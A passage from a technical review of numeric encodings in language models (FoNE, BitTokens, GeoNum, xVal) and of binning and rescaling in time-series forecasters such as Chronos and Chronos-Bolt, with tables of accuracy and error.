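The final normalisation layer limits the output, so the obvious remedy is to remove it. Naim and colleagues tried this and many other changes. The table gives mean squared errors for models trained with inputs and coefficients between −1 and 1. The test inputs were also in that range.

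| Version | Coefficients within ±1 | Coefficients within ±10 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 0.000009 | 27.1 |
| Final normalisation removed after training | 434 | 1,558 |
| Trained without final normalisation | 0.000004 | 36.0 |
| Trained with a doubled normalisation scale | 0.000009 | 38.7 |
| Small networks as encoder and number head | 0.00001 | 30.9 |
| Attention without softmax | 0.000009 | 29.7 |
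| Averaged examples instead of attention | 0.00007 | 41.9 |
| Least-squares step built in | 0.0007 | 0.08 |

Removing the layer after training ruins the model, because the other weights depend on it. A model trained without the layer has no such limit on its output. It was as accurate as the standard model on familiar data, but no better on large coefficients. The standard model is therefore not a correct line-fitting method with a cap on its output, because removing the cap should then have helped.

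Another attempt divided the answers in each prompt by their typical size and multiplied the prediction by the same amount. This helped with very large coefficients, but the error on familiar data rose from 0.000009 to 0.10.

Attention was the researchers' other suspect. To use the examples, the model has to combine information from many positions, and softmax decides how much weight each position gets. If the highest score is ahead of every other score by Δ, and there are n positions, its share of the weight is at least

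1 / (1 + (n − 1)e^(−Δ))

Large numbers produce large vectors, which can give one position a much higher attention score than the others. With 80 positions, a lead of 10 over every other position gives that position more than 99.6% of the attention, so the model practically ignores the rest of the prompt. When the new input came from a range nine times wider than in training, attention in the first layer used the equivalent of only about 1.8 positions on average. The researchers also prove that, in a simplified attention layer, the examples have hardly any influence on the output when the new input is very large.

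A large number among the examples can cause similar errors. In *SSA*, Naim, Bhar and colleagues (2025) gave a model the function f(x) = x with 100 as the first input, followed by −1.09, 0.78, 0.26 and 0.42. The first two examples were enough to determine the line, but the model then predicted 2.15 instead of 0.78 and 0.96 instead of 0.26. They replaced the exponential in softmax with a function that grows more slowly, so that a single high score gets less of the weight. This substantially reduced the errors on unfamiliar coefficients, though the model still performed poorly when both the inputs and the coefficients were far from the training data.

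Concentrated attention is probably only part of the cause. In the follow-up, flattening the attention weights after training increased the errors on large coefficients. Models trained with flatter weights or with several other replacements for softmax failed in much the same way as the standard model. The version that averaged the examples, which had neither attention nor normalisation, did worst of all the retrained models.

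More computation during training may help some designs generalise. *Beyond What Seems Necessary* (2026) analyses a simplified transformer that revises its estimate of the coefficients several times before answering. Training it with more revisions moves it towards a general gradient-descent method, which improves its results on unfamiliar data even when its training error is zero.

The only version in the table that stayed accurate has the fitting method built in. Its transformer reads only the inputs and turns each into 16 features. A fixed formula, a slightly modified form of least squares called ridge regression, then fits the answers to those features. Doubling all the answers in the prompt doubles the prediction, so large coefficients cause little trouble. The design's weaknesses are that someone has to know in advance which fitting method suits the problem, and that the features still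 come from a trained transformer. The test kept every input between −1 and 1, where those features are reliable, so it doesn't show what would happen with an input of 10.

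## Encoding a whole number as sine waves or as bits

xVal and the models that fit straight lines hold a number's whole value in the length of one vector, and their answers are close but rarely exact. If the value is spread over many coordinates instead, each digit can be readable while the number still takes up only one token. Two recent designs do this, one with sine waves and the other with the bits that computers use to store numbers.

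### A circle for every digit

Pretrained models learn to place numbers on circles when they train on text. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *FoNE*, compute the circles with a formula instead. Their Fourier Number Embedding, or FoNE, gives a number x one point for each of several periods T:

point(x, T) = (cos(2πx/T), sin(2πx/T))

The periods are 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, up to a limit that the designer fixes in advance. The phase is the point's position on the circle as a share of a full turn. For 4786, the phases are:

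| Period | Remainder of 4786 | Phase | Angle | Digit it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0.6 | 216° | 6 |
| 100 | 86 | 0.86 | 310° | 8 |
| 1,000 | 786 | 0.786 | 283° | 7 |
| 10,000 | 4786 | 0.4786 | 172° | 4 |

The first decimal of each phase is one digit of the number. The longest period alone would be enough in principle, but on that circle 4786 and 4787 are only 0.036 degrees apart. Numbers with decimals also need shorter periods, such as 1 and 0.1 for two decimal places.

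The model adds these coordinates to the embedding of a placeholder token. Every point is at distance 1 from the centre of its circle, so the vectors encoding all numbers have the same length, and a normalisation layer can rescale them without losing information.

To output a number, the model uses two coordinates of its last vector for each digit. It compares them with ten evenly spaced points, which stand for 0 to 9, and picks the best match. All the digits come out in one step, and the loss is the cross-entropy averaged over the digits. The output code is slightly simpler than the input code. For example, the tens digit of 4786 is encoded at phase 0.86 in the input, but the output point for an 8 is at exactly 0.8.

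### Addition as rotation

Adding two numbers adds their phases. For 4786 + 2357 = 7143:

| Period | Phase of 4786 | Phase of 2357 | Sum | Phase of 7143 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 0.3 |
| 100 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 1.43 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | 0.786 | 0.357 | 1.143 | 0.143 |
| 10,000 | 0.4786 | 0.2357 | 0.7143 | 0.7143 |

Dropping the whole turns gives the code for the answer. A network can do this with the standard formulas for adding angles a and b:

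cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

sin(a + b) = sin a · cos b + cos a · sin b

Addition on each circle uses only that circle's coordinates, and it needs no separate carry because each phase already includes the lower digits. The difficulty of carrying comes back when the model has to write the digits. The sum 4786 + 2213 is 6999, whose phase on the longest circle is 0.6999. To write 6 rather than 7 as the first digit, the model must either measure the angle very precisely or use the shorter circles.

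Multiplication has no such shortcut. The last digit of 4786 × 2357 depends only on 6 × 7, but the tens digit depends on 86 × 57, and the thousands digit depends on all eight digits. Kreitner, Hager and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Numeracy in Language Models through Single-token Number Encodings*, argue that a network must recover the digits from the phases, multiply them in pairs, carry, and turn the result back into phases. (This is the final version, slightly retitled, of the 2025 paper that called xVal extremely limited in range.) Their proof goes too far in requiring every circle of the product to use information about the whole of both numbers, which isn't true of the last digit of a product of whole numbers.

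They also tried putting the logarithm of each number on the circles. Because ln(xy) = ln x + ln y, multiplication then becomes a rotation, but addition no longer does. They tried to build a model that used both codes and chose between them, but failed.

### FoNE on short arithmetic problems

Zhou and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch, each on a single task, and changed only how they encoded numbers. The addition problems used numbers of up to six digits, three of them after the decimal point. The subtraction problems used numbers of up to five digits, and the multiplication problems had products of up to eight digits.

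| Encoding | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication | Training time per pass, addition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FoNE | 100% | 100% | 98.6% | 3 min 18 s |
| Digit tokens | 99.9% | 99.7% | 81.2% | 11 min 48 s |
| Chunk tokens | 97.9% | 91.7% | 8.1% | 6 min 46 s |
| xVal | 0.4% | 3.4% | 0% | 3 min 17 s |

FoNE did best even at multiplication, so a small network can learn the longer procedure for numbers of this size. xVal scored low because answers counted only if they were exactly right after rounding.

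FoNE also needed much less data, reaching 99% on the addition task with 6,400 training sums, while digit and chunk tokens needed 64 times as many. These 6,400 sums contain at most 12,800 of the million possible numbers from 0.000 to 999.999, so about 99% of the numbers in the test must have been absent from training. This is strong evidence of exact interpolation to new combinations of digits that had already appeared in each place during training.

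Representing each digit as a point on a circle worked better than giving it a single coordinate. When Zhou and colleagues used the digits themselves as coordinates, so that 567 became 5, 6 and 7, accuracy was at most 99.3% after 100 passes through the data. FoNE did better after six. They attribute the difference to normalisation, which makes the digit vectors for 888 and 999 nearly identical.

For numbers of up to 60 digits, they applied FoNE to groups of five digits and joined the results into one vector. The model got an average of 97.4% of sums right, but its training sums also had up to 60 digits, so this didn't test length extrapolation. To test that in a separate experiment, they went back to one token per digit, used FoNE's points as the digit embeddings, and added the place labels of Abacus Embeddings. After training on up to ten digits, this combination did better on numbers of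 up to 50 digits than Abacus Embeddings alone in all three runs. In this combination, the labels line up the digits of longer numbers, and FoNE only replaces the learned digit embeddings.

### Sixty-four bits for one number

Kreitner and colleagues propose BitTokens, an encoding that uses the standard 64-bit format in which computers store decimal numbers. The format represents a number as a power of two multiplied by a factor from 1 up to 2. For example, 6 is 1.5 × 2². One bit holds the sign, 11 hold the exponent plus 1023, and the remaining 52, called the significand, hold the factor's fractional part in halves, quarters, eighths and so on.

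| Number | As a power of two | Sign | Exponent | Significand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.5 × 2² | 0 | 10000000001 | 1000… |
| −6 | −1.5 × 2² | 1 | 10000000001 | 1000… |
| 7 | 1.75 × 2² | 0 | 10000000001 | 1100… |
| 12 | 1.5 × 2³ | 0 | 10000000010 | 1000… |

The exponent bits of 6 are 1025 in binary, which is 2 + 1023. The first significand bit is 1 because the factor, 1.5, includes a half, and the other 51 bits are 0.

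Each bit becomes a coordinate with the value −1 or 1, so all numbers again have codes of the same length. The model adds the code to a placeholder's embedding, along with the 64 bits of 1/x, which help with division. When Kreitner and colleagues left out the bits of 1/x, the division score fell from 0.995 to 0.351 out of 1.

This format suits multiplication. To compute 6 × 12, a model can add the exponents (2 + 3 = 5) and multiply the significands (1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25). The result, 2.25 × 2⁵, is 72. The model still has to multiply the significands, but it gets their bits directly instead of having to recover them from phases. Addition is less direct than with FoNE, since the model has to line up the two significands before adding them.

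The number head computes a probability for each bit and outputs a 1 if it is above 0.5. The loss is the cross-entropy for each bit, with all bits weighted equally, so the loss doesn't measure numerical distance. If the right answer is 7, answering 8 gets four bits wrong, while answering 3 gets only two wrong. Kreitner and colleagues report that the models handle this in practice, and that equal weights help by making the model attend to the bits that encode small differences, which are the hardest to get right.

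Predicting all the bits at once also has a drawback that the split encodings had in the xVal experiments, which is that the model predicts each bit independently of the others. If 7 and 8 seem about equally likely, each of the four bits that differ has a probability near 0.5, and the head could combine them into a different number.

### Five encodings on nine tasks

Kreitner and colleagues trained a 117-million-parameter transformer with each encoding on up to ten billion tokens. The data included positive and negative numbers with up to 15 significant digits and magnitudes from 10⁻¹⁴ to 10¹⁵, so it was far more varied than the data in Zhou and colleagues' tests. Kreitner and colleagues rescaled the numbers logarithmically to fit this range into xVal.

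Each model learned six of the tasks together, along with ordinary web text. The table shows the percentage of answers that were exactly right.

| Task | Digit tokens | Chunk tokens | xVal | FoNE | BitTokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest or smallest in a list | 99.1 | 99.1 | 0.1 | 85.9 | 99.9 |
| Choosing the right interval | 99.2 | 99.3 | 32.4 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| Sorting | 95.5 | 92.7 | 0.0 | 57.4 | 99.8 |
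| Addition and subtraction | 96.2 | 92.6 | 0.2 | 76.7 | 97.7 |
| Multiplication | 78.4 | 29.0 | 3.0 | 16.4 | 97.8 |
| Division | 51.4 | 37.9 | 1.3 | 13.6 | 98.2 |

BitTokens did best on every task, with a large lead in multiplication and division. FoNE's accuracy in multiplication was 16%, compared with 99% in Zhou and colleagues' test. The longer numbers and the mixture of tasks probably both contributed to the lower accuracy.

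BitTokens may outperform digit and chunk tokens partly because the model trains on more problems. An addition problem and its answer take about 8 tokens with BitTokens, 31 with chunk tokens and 49 with digit tokens, so the same number of training tokens covers about six times as many problems with BitTokens as with digit tokens. When the models learned one task at a time, digit tokens caught up with BitTokens in addition and came close in multiplication. FoNE and xVal use about as few tokens as BitTokens, so the number of training problems can't explain its lead over them.

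BitTokens' lead in multiplication also depended on the order of the training problems. Kreitner and colleagues started with easy problems and moved to harder ones as each model improved. Without this ordering, BitTokens' multiplication score fell from 0.991 to 0.385, below the 0.484 of digit tokens. The score is roughly the share of the 15 significant digits that are right before the first mistake.

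Digit and chunk tokens did better than BitTokens on the three tasks that take several steps of arithmetic. The researchers trained a separate model for each of these, and the table uses the same score:

| Task | Digit tokens | Chunk tokens | xVal | FoNE | BitTokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of a list | 0.965 | 0.976 | 0.060 | 0.444 | 0.534 |
| Standard deviation | 0.420 | 0.365 | 0.057 | 0.191 | 0.354 |
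| Powers and roots | 0.450 | 0.403 | 0.047 | 0.366 | 0.391 |

Kreitner and colleagues suggest that writing an answer in several tokens gives a model more computation, because each new token takes another pass through all the layers. The model can also use the digits it has already written as intermediate results. A model with BitTokens must produce the whole answer in a single pass through six layers. Its results when calculating means fit this explanation. It did well on lists such as 5231.41, 5231.67 and 5231.92, where only the last digits matter, and much worse when the numbers shared no leading digits.

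### The same calculations in models from 2025

To show why a more efficient encoding might be useful, Kreitner and colleagues gave eight large models 500 problems from each task's test set and told them not to use tools. The models were GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3 235B, DeepSeek V3.1, Kimi K2 and Llama 4 Maverick. All eight were released in 2025, so the results don't cover models from late 2026.

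Comparing and sorting numbers was easy for nearly all of them. Multiplication was not. With little or no reasoning, the models that allowed this setting got only 14% to 23% of the products exactly right. Six of the eight could also reason at length before answering:

| Model | Tokens per multiplication | Products exactly right | Tokens per power or root | Powers and roots exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
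| GPT-5 | 8,749 | 97.8% | 28,086 | 46.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 1,820 | 87.2% | 2,815 | 13.4% |
| Qwen3 235B | 5,789 | 64.2% | 9,889 | 10.4% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 6,921 | 63.6% | 9,459 | 10.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11,901 | 42.2% | 8,748 | 8.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13,698 | 27.8% | 20,149 | 5.6% |

The range in the paper's summary, 5,000 to 30,000 tokens for a single hard calculation, fits five of these six models. The exception, gpt-oss-120b, used at most about 3,100 tokens and still came second in multiplication. Across models, using more tokens didn't reliably give better answers, although GPT-5 went from getting 14% of products right to 98% when it reasoned at length. The researchers couldn't rule out that the closed models used hidden tools.

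The small BitTokens model also got 97.8% of the products right, with only two output tokens per problem, but it had trained on multiplication problems drawn in the same way as those in the test. This result shows that a small network can do this much arithmetic in one pass. Kreitner and colleagues leave open whether a large general-purpose model would learn it as well.

### Keeping the ordinary tokens

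Replacing every number token is a large change to a finished model. A more cautious approach keeps the ordinary tokens and adds information about the number's value. Zhou and colleagues did this by adding a simplified FoNE vector to each number token in a one-billion-parameter Llama model. They then trained this model and an unmodified copy on 15 billion tokens of mathematical text. Accuracy in four-digit addition was 59% with FoNE and 51% without it, and scores on a general-knowledge test were almost the same.

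In January 2026, Dutulescu and colleagues published a version for digit tokens that places one extra vector before each number. A small recurrent network computes this vector from the number's digits, its sign, and how many digits and decimal places it has. The researchers considered feeding in the plain value but judged it would be unstable for large numbers.

Writing a number is harder, because the model has to produce the extra vector before it has chosen any digits. It therefore predicts the vector from its internal state, then writes the digits guided by that prediction. Training combines three losses: one for the digits written after the true vector, one for the digits written after the predicted vector, and one for the difference between the two vectors. This doubles the compute needed for training.

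They trained versions of GPT-2 from scratch on number problems. The extra vector raised the share of exactly right answers from 68.7% to 72.4%. The benefit varied a lot by task:

| Task | Digit tokens alone | With the extra vector |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 66.0% | 68.2% |
| Subtraction | 77.2% | 78.8% |
| Multiplication | 24.5% | 36.7% |
| Division, answer as a fraction | 46.4% | 64.6% |
| Division, answer as a whole number | 73.9% | 70.9% |
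| Remainder after division | 7.6% | 5.1% |

A simpler method, which writes each number's digit count as text before the number, did worse overall at 63.3% but reached 54.5% in multiplication. Much of the gain in multiplication might therefore come from knowing the length of the answer in advance. The problems used numbers of at most seven digits in both training and testing, so the experiment did not test extrapolation.

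### GeoNum inside and outside its training range

*GeoNum* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did test larger numbers. Its encoding gives each digit of the whole part a coordinate that also includes everything to its right, so 3456.78 becomes 3.45678, 4.5678, 5.678 and 6.78. These coordinates contain the same remainders as FoNE's phases, but each runs along a straight line from 0 to 10 instead of around a circle. A separate circle encodes the fraction, 0.78.

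Jin and colleagues' formula has jumps, although they present the code as continuous. When the number goes from 3999.99 to 4000, the hundreds coordinate drops from 9.9999 to 0, and the tens and units coordinates also drop from just under 10 to 0. Only the fraction avoids this kind of jump, because it is encoded on a circle.

The researchers fitted GeoNum to Llama 3.2 models and report better interpolation, based on the share of answers within 0.1% of the right value. With GeoNum, the three-billion-parameter model reached 71%, 52% and 45% on three sets of arithmetic problems, compared with 62%, 35% and 39% when fine-tuned with its ordinary tokens. These results show better precision on familiar kinds of numbers, but they don't directly test gaps, because the researchers did not withhold a band of values from training as Golkar and colleagues did for xVal.

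In the extrapolation experiment, the training numbers ranged from −50 to 50, and the test numbers came from three wider ranges. The paper does not name the measure in the table, but higher values are better.

| Method | −200 to 200 | −1,000 to 1,000 | −5,000 to 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GeoNum | 0.356 | 0.274 | 0.213 |
| FoNE | 0.309 | 0.227 | 0.164 |
| xVal | 0.284 | 0.192 | 0.118 |
| Fine-tuning with ordinary tokens | 0.218 | 0.139 | 0.073 |
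| No extra training | 0.147 | 0.082 | 0.041 |

GeoNum scored highest in every range and lost the smallest share of its score as the range grew, but its scores were low throughout. Leaving the training range explains only part of the decline. The model without extra training had no boundary at 50, and its score fell too, so larger numbers must be harder in themselves. The test also mixes several kinds of generalisation, since the widest range includes four-digit numbers, two digits longer than any in training, while the narrowest still includes every training value. Without a score for −50 to 50, we can't tell how much each method lost at the edge of the training range.

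### What a code can express and what a model has learned

Zhou and colleagues describe FoNE as free of range limitations, and BitTokens can express numbers up to about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸. But a model learns to use an encoding only for the numbers in its training data. Kreitner and colleagues trained and tested BitTokens on numbers drawn from the same range by the same procedure, and kept the answers within that range too. Their near-perfect scores therefore measure interpolation to new numbers of familiar sizes. Zhou and colleagues also used the same range for training and testing when they tested FoNE as a single token.

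The codes suggest how a FoNE model would fail on larger numbers. If its periods go up to 10,000, then 14,786 has the same code as 4,786, because the extra 10,000 is a whole number of turns on every circle. Adding a circle with period 100,000 would give the two numbers different codes, but the model would still lack training on most of the new circle. If all the training numbers are below 10,000, their phases on that circle lie between 0 and 0.1 of a turn. The number 50,000 has a phase of 0.5, where no layer has been trained. The model would also have no training in producing a ten-thousands digit above 1, since that digit was 0 in every training answer or, in some sums, 1.

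In BitTokens, the exponent bits are the weak point. This table separates the first five from the other six:

| Number | First five exponent bits | Other six |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻¹⁴ | 01111 | 010000 |
| 1 | 01111 | 111111 |
| 6 | 10000 | 000001 |
| just under 10¹⁵ | 10000 | 110000 |
| 2⁶⁵, about 3.7 × 10¹⁹ | 10001 | 000000 |

For every nonzero number in the training range, the first five bits are either 01111, for numbers below 2, or 10000, for the rest. Each of these bits varies during training, but never independently of the others. A model could therefore learn that the fifth bit is always the opposite of the first, which is true of every nonzero training number. At 2⁶⁵ that rule gives 10000 instead of 10001, and the number head would output 2. Just above 10¹⁵, only the last six bits form new combinations, so a model might still work there and fail badly only at larger numbers. Nobody has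 reported this experiment for BitTokens, so the size and location of the errors are predictions from the code.

Digit tokens avoid one part of this problem. The embedding of a 5 is the same in every place, so what a model learns about a 5 in the units place can help with a 5 in the millions place, once the model can align the places. In FoNE and BitTokens, each place has its own coordinates, and the layers read them with separate weights, so learning to rotate one circle does not automatically teach a model to rotate the next.

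The addition experiments by Barman and colleagues come closest to testing such a code outside the training range. The vector they added combined sine waves with periods from 0.001 to 10¹², a term that grows with the logarithm of the number, and a sign. The logarithm keeps growing smoothly as numbers get longer, so the vector could express the size of a 17-digit number. The model still failed on most sums only one or two digits longer than those in training.

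Wider training data could help, just as random starting points help Abacus Embeddings. If a model trained on numbers from across the whole 64-bit format, even a few at each size, every exponent bit would vary independently. Handling larger numbers would then be interpolation, up to the limit of the format.

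## Forecasting time series from binned values

A time series is a list of measurements taken at regular intervals, such as daily sales, and a forecasting model predicts the values that come next. Training on numbers of every size is one way to keep a model from receiving unfamiliar magnitudes. Forecasting models get much of the same effect more easily by rescaling each series to a standard size before processing it. Ansari, Stella and colleagues (2024), in *Chronos*, built such a model from an ordinary language-model design. Each token in its vocabulary stands for a bin, a small interval of values.

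### From measurements to tokens and back

Chronos reads up to 512 past values, called the context, and was designed to forecast up to 64 more. It computes s, the average absolute value in the context, and divides every value by s. It then sorts the results into 4,094 bins of equal width, with centres from −15 to 15. The two outermost bins also include any values beyond them.

If the context is 1, 2, 4, 8, then s is 15/4 = 3.75. The table shows these values and the ones that would follow if the doubling continued. Bin numbers run from lowest to highest.

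| Value | Divided by s | Bin | Value after decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27 | 2,084 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.53 | 2,120 | 1.99 |
| 4 | 1.07 | 2,193 | 4.00 |
| 8 | 2.13 | 2,339 | 8.01 |
| 16 | 4.27 | 2,630 | 16.01 |
| 32 | 8.53 | 3,212 | 32.01 |
| 64 | 17.07 | 4,094 | 56.25 |
| 128 | 34.13 | 4,094 | 56.25 |

The highest value Chronos can output here is 15 × 3.75 = 56.25, so a forecast can follow the doubling to 16 and 32 but not to 64. Within the range, rounding to the nearest bin adds an error of at most half a bin's width. *Byte Pair Encoding for Efficient Time Series Forecasting* (2025) gives this bound as the width of the range divided by twice the number of bins, which is about 0.014 in this example. Outside the range, the error has no bound, and is 7.75 for 64 and 71.75 for 128.

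The rest is ordinary language modelling. Ansari and colleagues trained transformers with 20 million to 710 million parameters to predict the next bin, using cross-entropy loss. The training data came from about 890,000 real series, plus artificial ones. To make a forecast, the model samples a bin from its predicted probabilities, appends it to the series and repeats, keeping the scale s fixed throughout. In their tests, the researchers generated 20 possible futures this way and used the median as the main forecast.

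Chronos clearly beat LLMTime on 27 datasets that Chronos had not trained on. LLMTime writes rescaled values as digits and has a general-purpose language model continue the text. The result doesn't show that bins are better than digits, because Chronos had trained on time series and LLMTime's language models had not been adapted to them.

### What rescaling repairs

The series 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 8,000 has an s of 3,750 and produces the same tokens as 1, 2, 4, 8. Chronos therefore gives it the same forecasts, multiplied by 1,000. It can forecast a series in the billions even if no training series had values that large, because rescaling brings them into a familiar range. The transformers that fitted straight lines lacked this property.

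Adding a constant, however, can make the bins too coarse for the series. For 1,001, 1,002, 1,004, 1,008, s is 1,003.75 and each bin is about 7.4 wide. The first three values fall into the same bin, so the decoded series would be roughly 1,004, 1,004, 1,004, 1,012. The doubling steps are lost before the values reach the model. Ansari and colleagues show the same loss of precision with a wave shifted far above zero. They suggest standardising such series by subtracting the context's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

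Rescaling also removes information about absolute size. A series of percentages climbing towards 100 can have the same tokens as a series of sales figures, and nothing in the input indicates that only the percentages have to stop at 100.

Values of a familiar magnitude can still form an unfamiliar pattern. In *Re(Visiting) Time Series Foundation Models in Finance*, Rahimikia, Ni and Wang (2025) applied the largest Chronos model to daily stock returns. Its squared error was on average 47% higher than that of always predicting zero when it had five days of context, and 1.4% higher when it had 512 days. Stock returns are very hard to predict, and a conventional machine-learning method only about matched the zero forecast. But a smaller Chronos model, trained from scratch on financial data with the same kind of rescaling, avoided the very large errors with short contexts.

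### A ceiling that moves with the context

The ceiling of 15s matters much more for some trends than for others. If a series rises in a straight line from zero, s is about half the latest value, so the ceiling is about 7.5 times the latest value. A line that has already run for 512 steps rises by only an eighth over the next 64, so Chronos can't reach its ceiling on such a series.

Exponential growth is different. If the context contains n values, starting at 1 and doubling each time, the ceiling is

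15s = 15 × (2ⁿ − 1) / n

The latest value is 2ⁿ⁻¹, so the ceiling is about 30/n times the latest value:

| Values in the context | Latest value | Ceiling | Further doublings that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8 | 56.25 | 2 |
| 10 | 512 | 1,534.5 | 1 |
| 20 | 524,288 | about 786,000 | 0 |
| 30 | 536,870,912 | 536,870,911.5 | 0 |

A longer history makes the problem worse, because the many small early values lower the average. With more than 30 values in the context, even the latest is too large for Chronos to represent correctly.

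A series with no trend can also exceed the ceiling. If it is zero except for a spike of 1 every twentieth step, s is 0.05 and the ceiling is 0.75, so Chronos can't represent the spikes. It can represent them if they occur every tenth step, because the ceiling is then 1.5.

For exponential trends, Ansari and colleagues suggest taking logarithms first. The base-2 logarithms of 1, 2, 4, 8 are 0, 1, 2, 3, which form a straight line. Their average is 1.5, so the ceiling is 15 times that, 22.5, or about 5.9 million after converting back. But each bin now covers a fixed percentage, about 0.8% in this example, so large values are less precise. The method also requires every value to be positive.

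### Trends missed below the ceiling

When Ansari and colleagues tested a 200-million-parameter Chronos model on artificial series, it continued a linear trend accurately but struggled with an exponential one. They suggest that the training data may have contained too few exponential trends. More examples could teach a model to follow steeper growth, but training cannot remove the ceiling, because the model has no bins for values above it.

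Forecasts can miss a trend even when the values are well below the ceiling. In a forecast of airline passenger numbers from 120 months of context, the median flattened out while the actual numbers kept rising. With 144 months, it followed the trend more closely. The ceiling was several times higher than any value in the series, so it can't have caused the flattening.

The highest bins may also be hard to use because they are rare in training. The rescaled values in a context have an average absolute value of 1, so at most a tenth of them can be 10 or larger, and usually far fewer are. Training therefore mostly lowers the probability of these bins. Fujisawa and Kanai's transformer probably avoided answers above 3000 for a similar reason.

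### Where to put the bins

With a fixed number of bins, a wider range means coarser bins. Roger, Legate and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vocabularies, Big Gains*, tested this trade-off by training a 600-million-parameter Qwen 3 model with different binning schemes. One scheme followed Chronos. Another kept Chronos's rescaling but made the bins narrower near the middle, following a bell curve. A third standardised the values and used bins of equal width. The table shows the errors of models that started from Qwen's pretrained weights, relative to a simple forecast that repeats the previous value, so lower is better.

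| Scheme | 512 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided by average size, equal bins | 4.87 | 3.15 | 2.47 |
| Divided by average size, bell-curve bins | 2.81 | 2.52 | 2.55 |
| Standardised, equal bins | 2.34 | 2.39 | 2.59 |

With 4,096 tokens, the design of the bins hardly mattered. With 512, the Chronos scheme had about twice the error of the standardised one, probably because most of its bins covered ranges with little data. The smallest vocabulary had the lowest error in the table, so narrower bins are not always better. Ansari and colleagues expected this, because narrower bins leave fewer training examples for each bin. These scores are averages over many series and don't show which scheme works best for values outside the range.

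The two groups disagree on whether pretraining on text helps. Ansari and colleagues found that language-model weights gave no advantage over random weights, while Roger and colleagues found that language-model weights lowered the error in seven of nine comparisons.

### Forecasters without bins

Most newer forecasting models don't use bins. *Rethinking Time Series Tokenization from a Frequency Perspective* (2026) calls binning a marginal approach and notes that many current models divide a series into patches, short runs of consecutive values. A small network turns each patch of real numbers into a vector, much as Alberts and colleagues' encoder does for a single number.

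Google's TimesFM works this way, as does Chronos-Bolt, a successor to Chronos from the same group. TimesFM outputs a patch of future values and is trained with squared error. According to *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), Bolt standardises the series and predicts 64 steps at a time. For each step, it outputs several quantiles, which are values that the outcome should fall below with a given probability (the 0.5 quantile is the median).

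Ansari, Shchur and colleagues (2025), in *Chronos-2*, add a step that compresses large values. If μ and σ are the context's mean and standard deviation, the model reads

z = sinh⁻¹((x − μ) / σ)

and converts each output back with x = μ + σ · sinh(z). The inverse hyperbolic sine, sinh⁻¹, is nearly a straight line close to zero and grows like a logarithm further out. Unlike a logarithm, it also accepts zero and negative numbers. For the context 1, 2, 4, 8, μ is 3.75 and σ is about 2.68:

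| Value | Input to Chronos, before binning | Input to Chronos-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2.13 | 1.24 |
| 16 | 4.27 | 2.22 |
| 32 | 8.53 | 3.05 |
| 64 | 17.07 (above the ceiling) | 3.81 |
| 128 | 34.13 (above the ceiling) | 4.53 |

Far from the mean, each doubling adds only about 0.7, so an output of 64 or 128 is not much further from familiar values than 32 is. There is no highest bin, but a normalisation layer before the output can still limit its range.

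Chronos-2 predicts 21 quantiles. Its loss for the quantile q is q times the error if the prediction is too low and (1 − q) times the error if it is too high. For the 0.9 quantile, the loss is 0.9 when the prediction is one unit too low and 0.1 when it is one unit too high, which pushes the prediction up to a value that only a tenth of outcomes exceed. Unlike cross-entropy over bins, this loss depends on how far the prediction is from the true value.

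### Choosing a familiar value or settling in between

*Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (Yu, Maddix and colleagues, 2025) compares Chronos with Chronos-Bolt. The two models have the same underlying transformer design and are similar in size and training data. In one test, the series switched at random between 0 and 1. Chronos predicted 0 or 1, while Chronos-Bolt and a third model, TimesFM, predicted values in between. When the series alternated regularly, all three made similar forecasts. As the researchers added randomness, the forecasts from Chronos-Bolt and TimesFM moved further from 0 and 1.

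The training losses explain this. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, squared error is lowest for a prediction of 0.5. Bolt's loss for the median is the same for any prediction from 0 to 1. Cross-entropy is lowest when the model gives half the probability to the bin containing 0, half to the bin containing 1, and none to the bins between them.

Part of the contrast depends on how a program turns the output into a single forecast. Averaging many Chronos samples, as Rahimikia and colleagues did, would also give about 0.5. Bolt's lower and upper quantiles could in principle be 0 and 1, but Bolt gives them for each step separately. Each Chronos sample, by contrast, is a complete possible future that jumps between the two values as the real series does.

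The inputs also differ. Bins start with random vectors, so Chronos has to learn their order from data, as language models do with number tokens. It learns the order imperfectly, and its vectors for nearby values stay more distinct than Bolt's. In a series that alternated between large and small swings, Chronos followed the small swings better, while Bolt, TimesFM and Moirai, another patch-based model, got worse at this as the difference in size between the swings grew. To rule out an effect of long patches, Yu and colleagues trained a version of Bolt that reads one value at a time, but it still used a different loss function from Chronos.

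Distinct vectors also make it easier for a model to find an earlier stretch that resembles the latest values and copy what came next. Copying works well on repeating patterns but can get a trend wrong. In one example, the swings of a series grew and then shrank. Chronos copied the earlier growth and forecast larger swings, while Bolt correctly forecast that they would keep shrinking.

### Trends that leave the range of the context

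If the ceiling were the main reason models miss trends, models without bins should follow them. Cherif (2026), in *Trend strength predicts when generative foundation models win*, tested this with artificial series that combined a known trend, a seasonal pattern and noise. The table shows the slope of each 24-step forecast divided by the true slope, so 1 means the slope is correct and 0 means the forecast is flat. Exponential smoothing and Theta are classical statistical methods.

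| Trend | Exponential smoothing | Theta | Chronos-Bolt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1.02 | 0.66 | 0.80 |
| Levelling off | 1.34 | 1.16 | 0.49 |
| Exponential | 0.98 | 0.67 | 0.36 |

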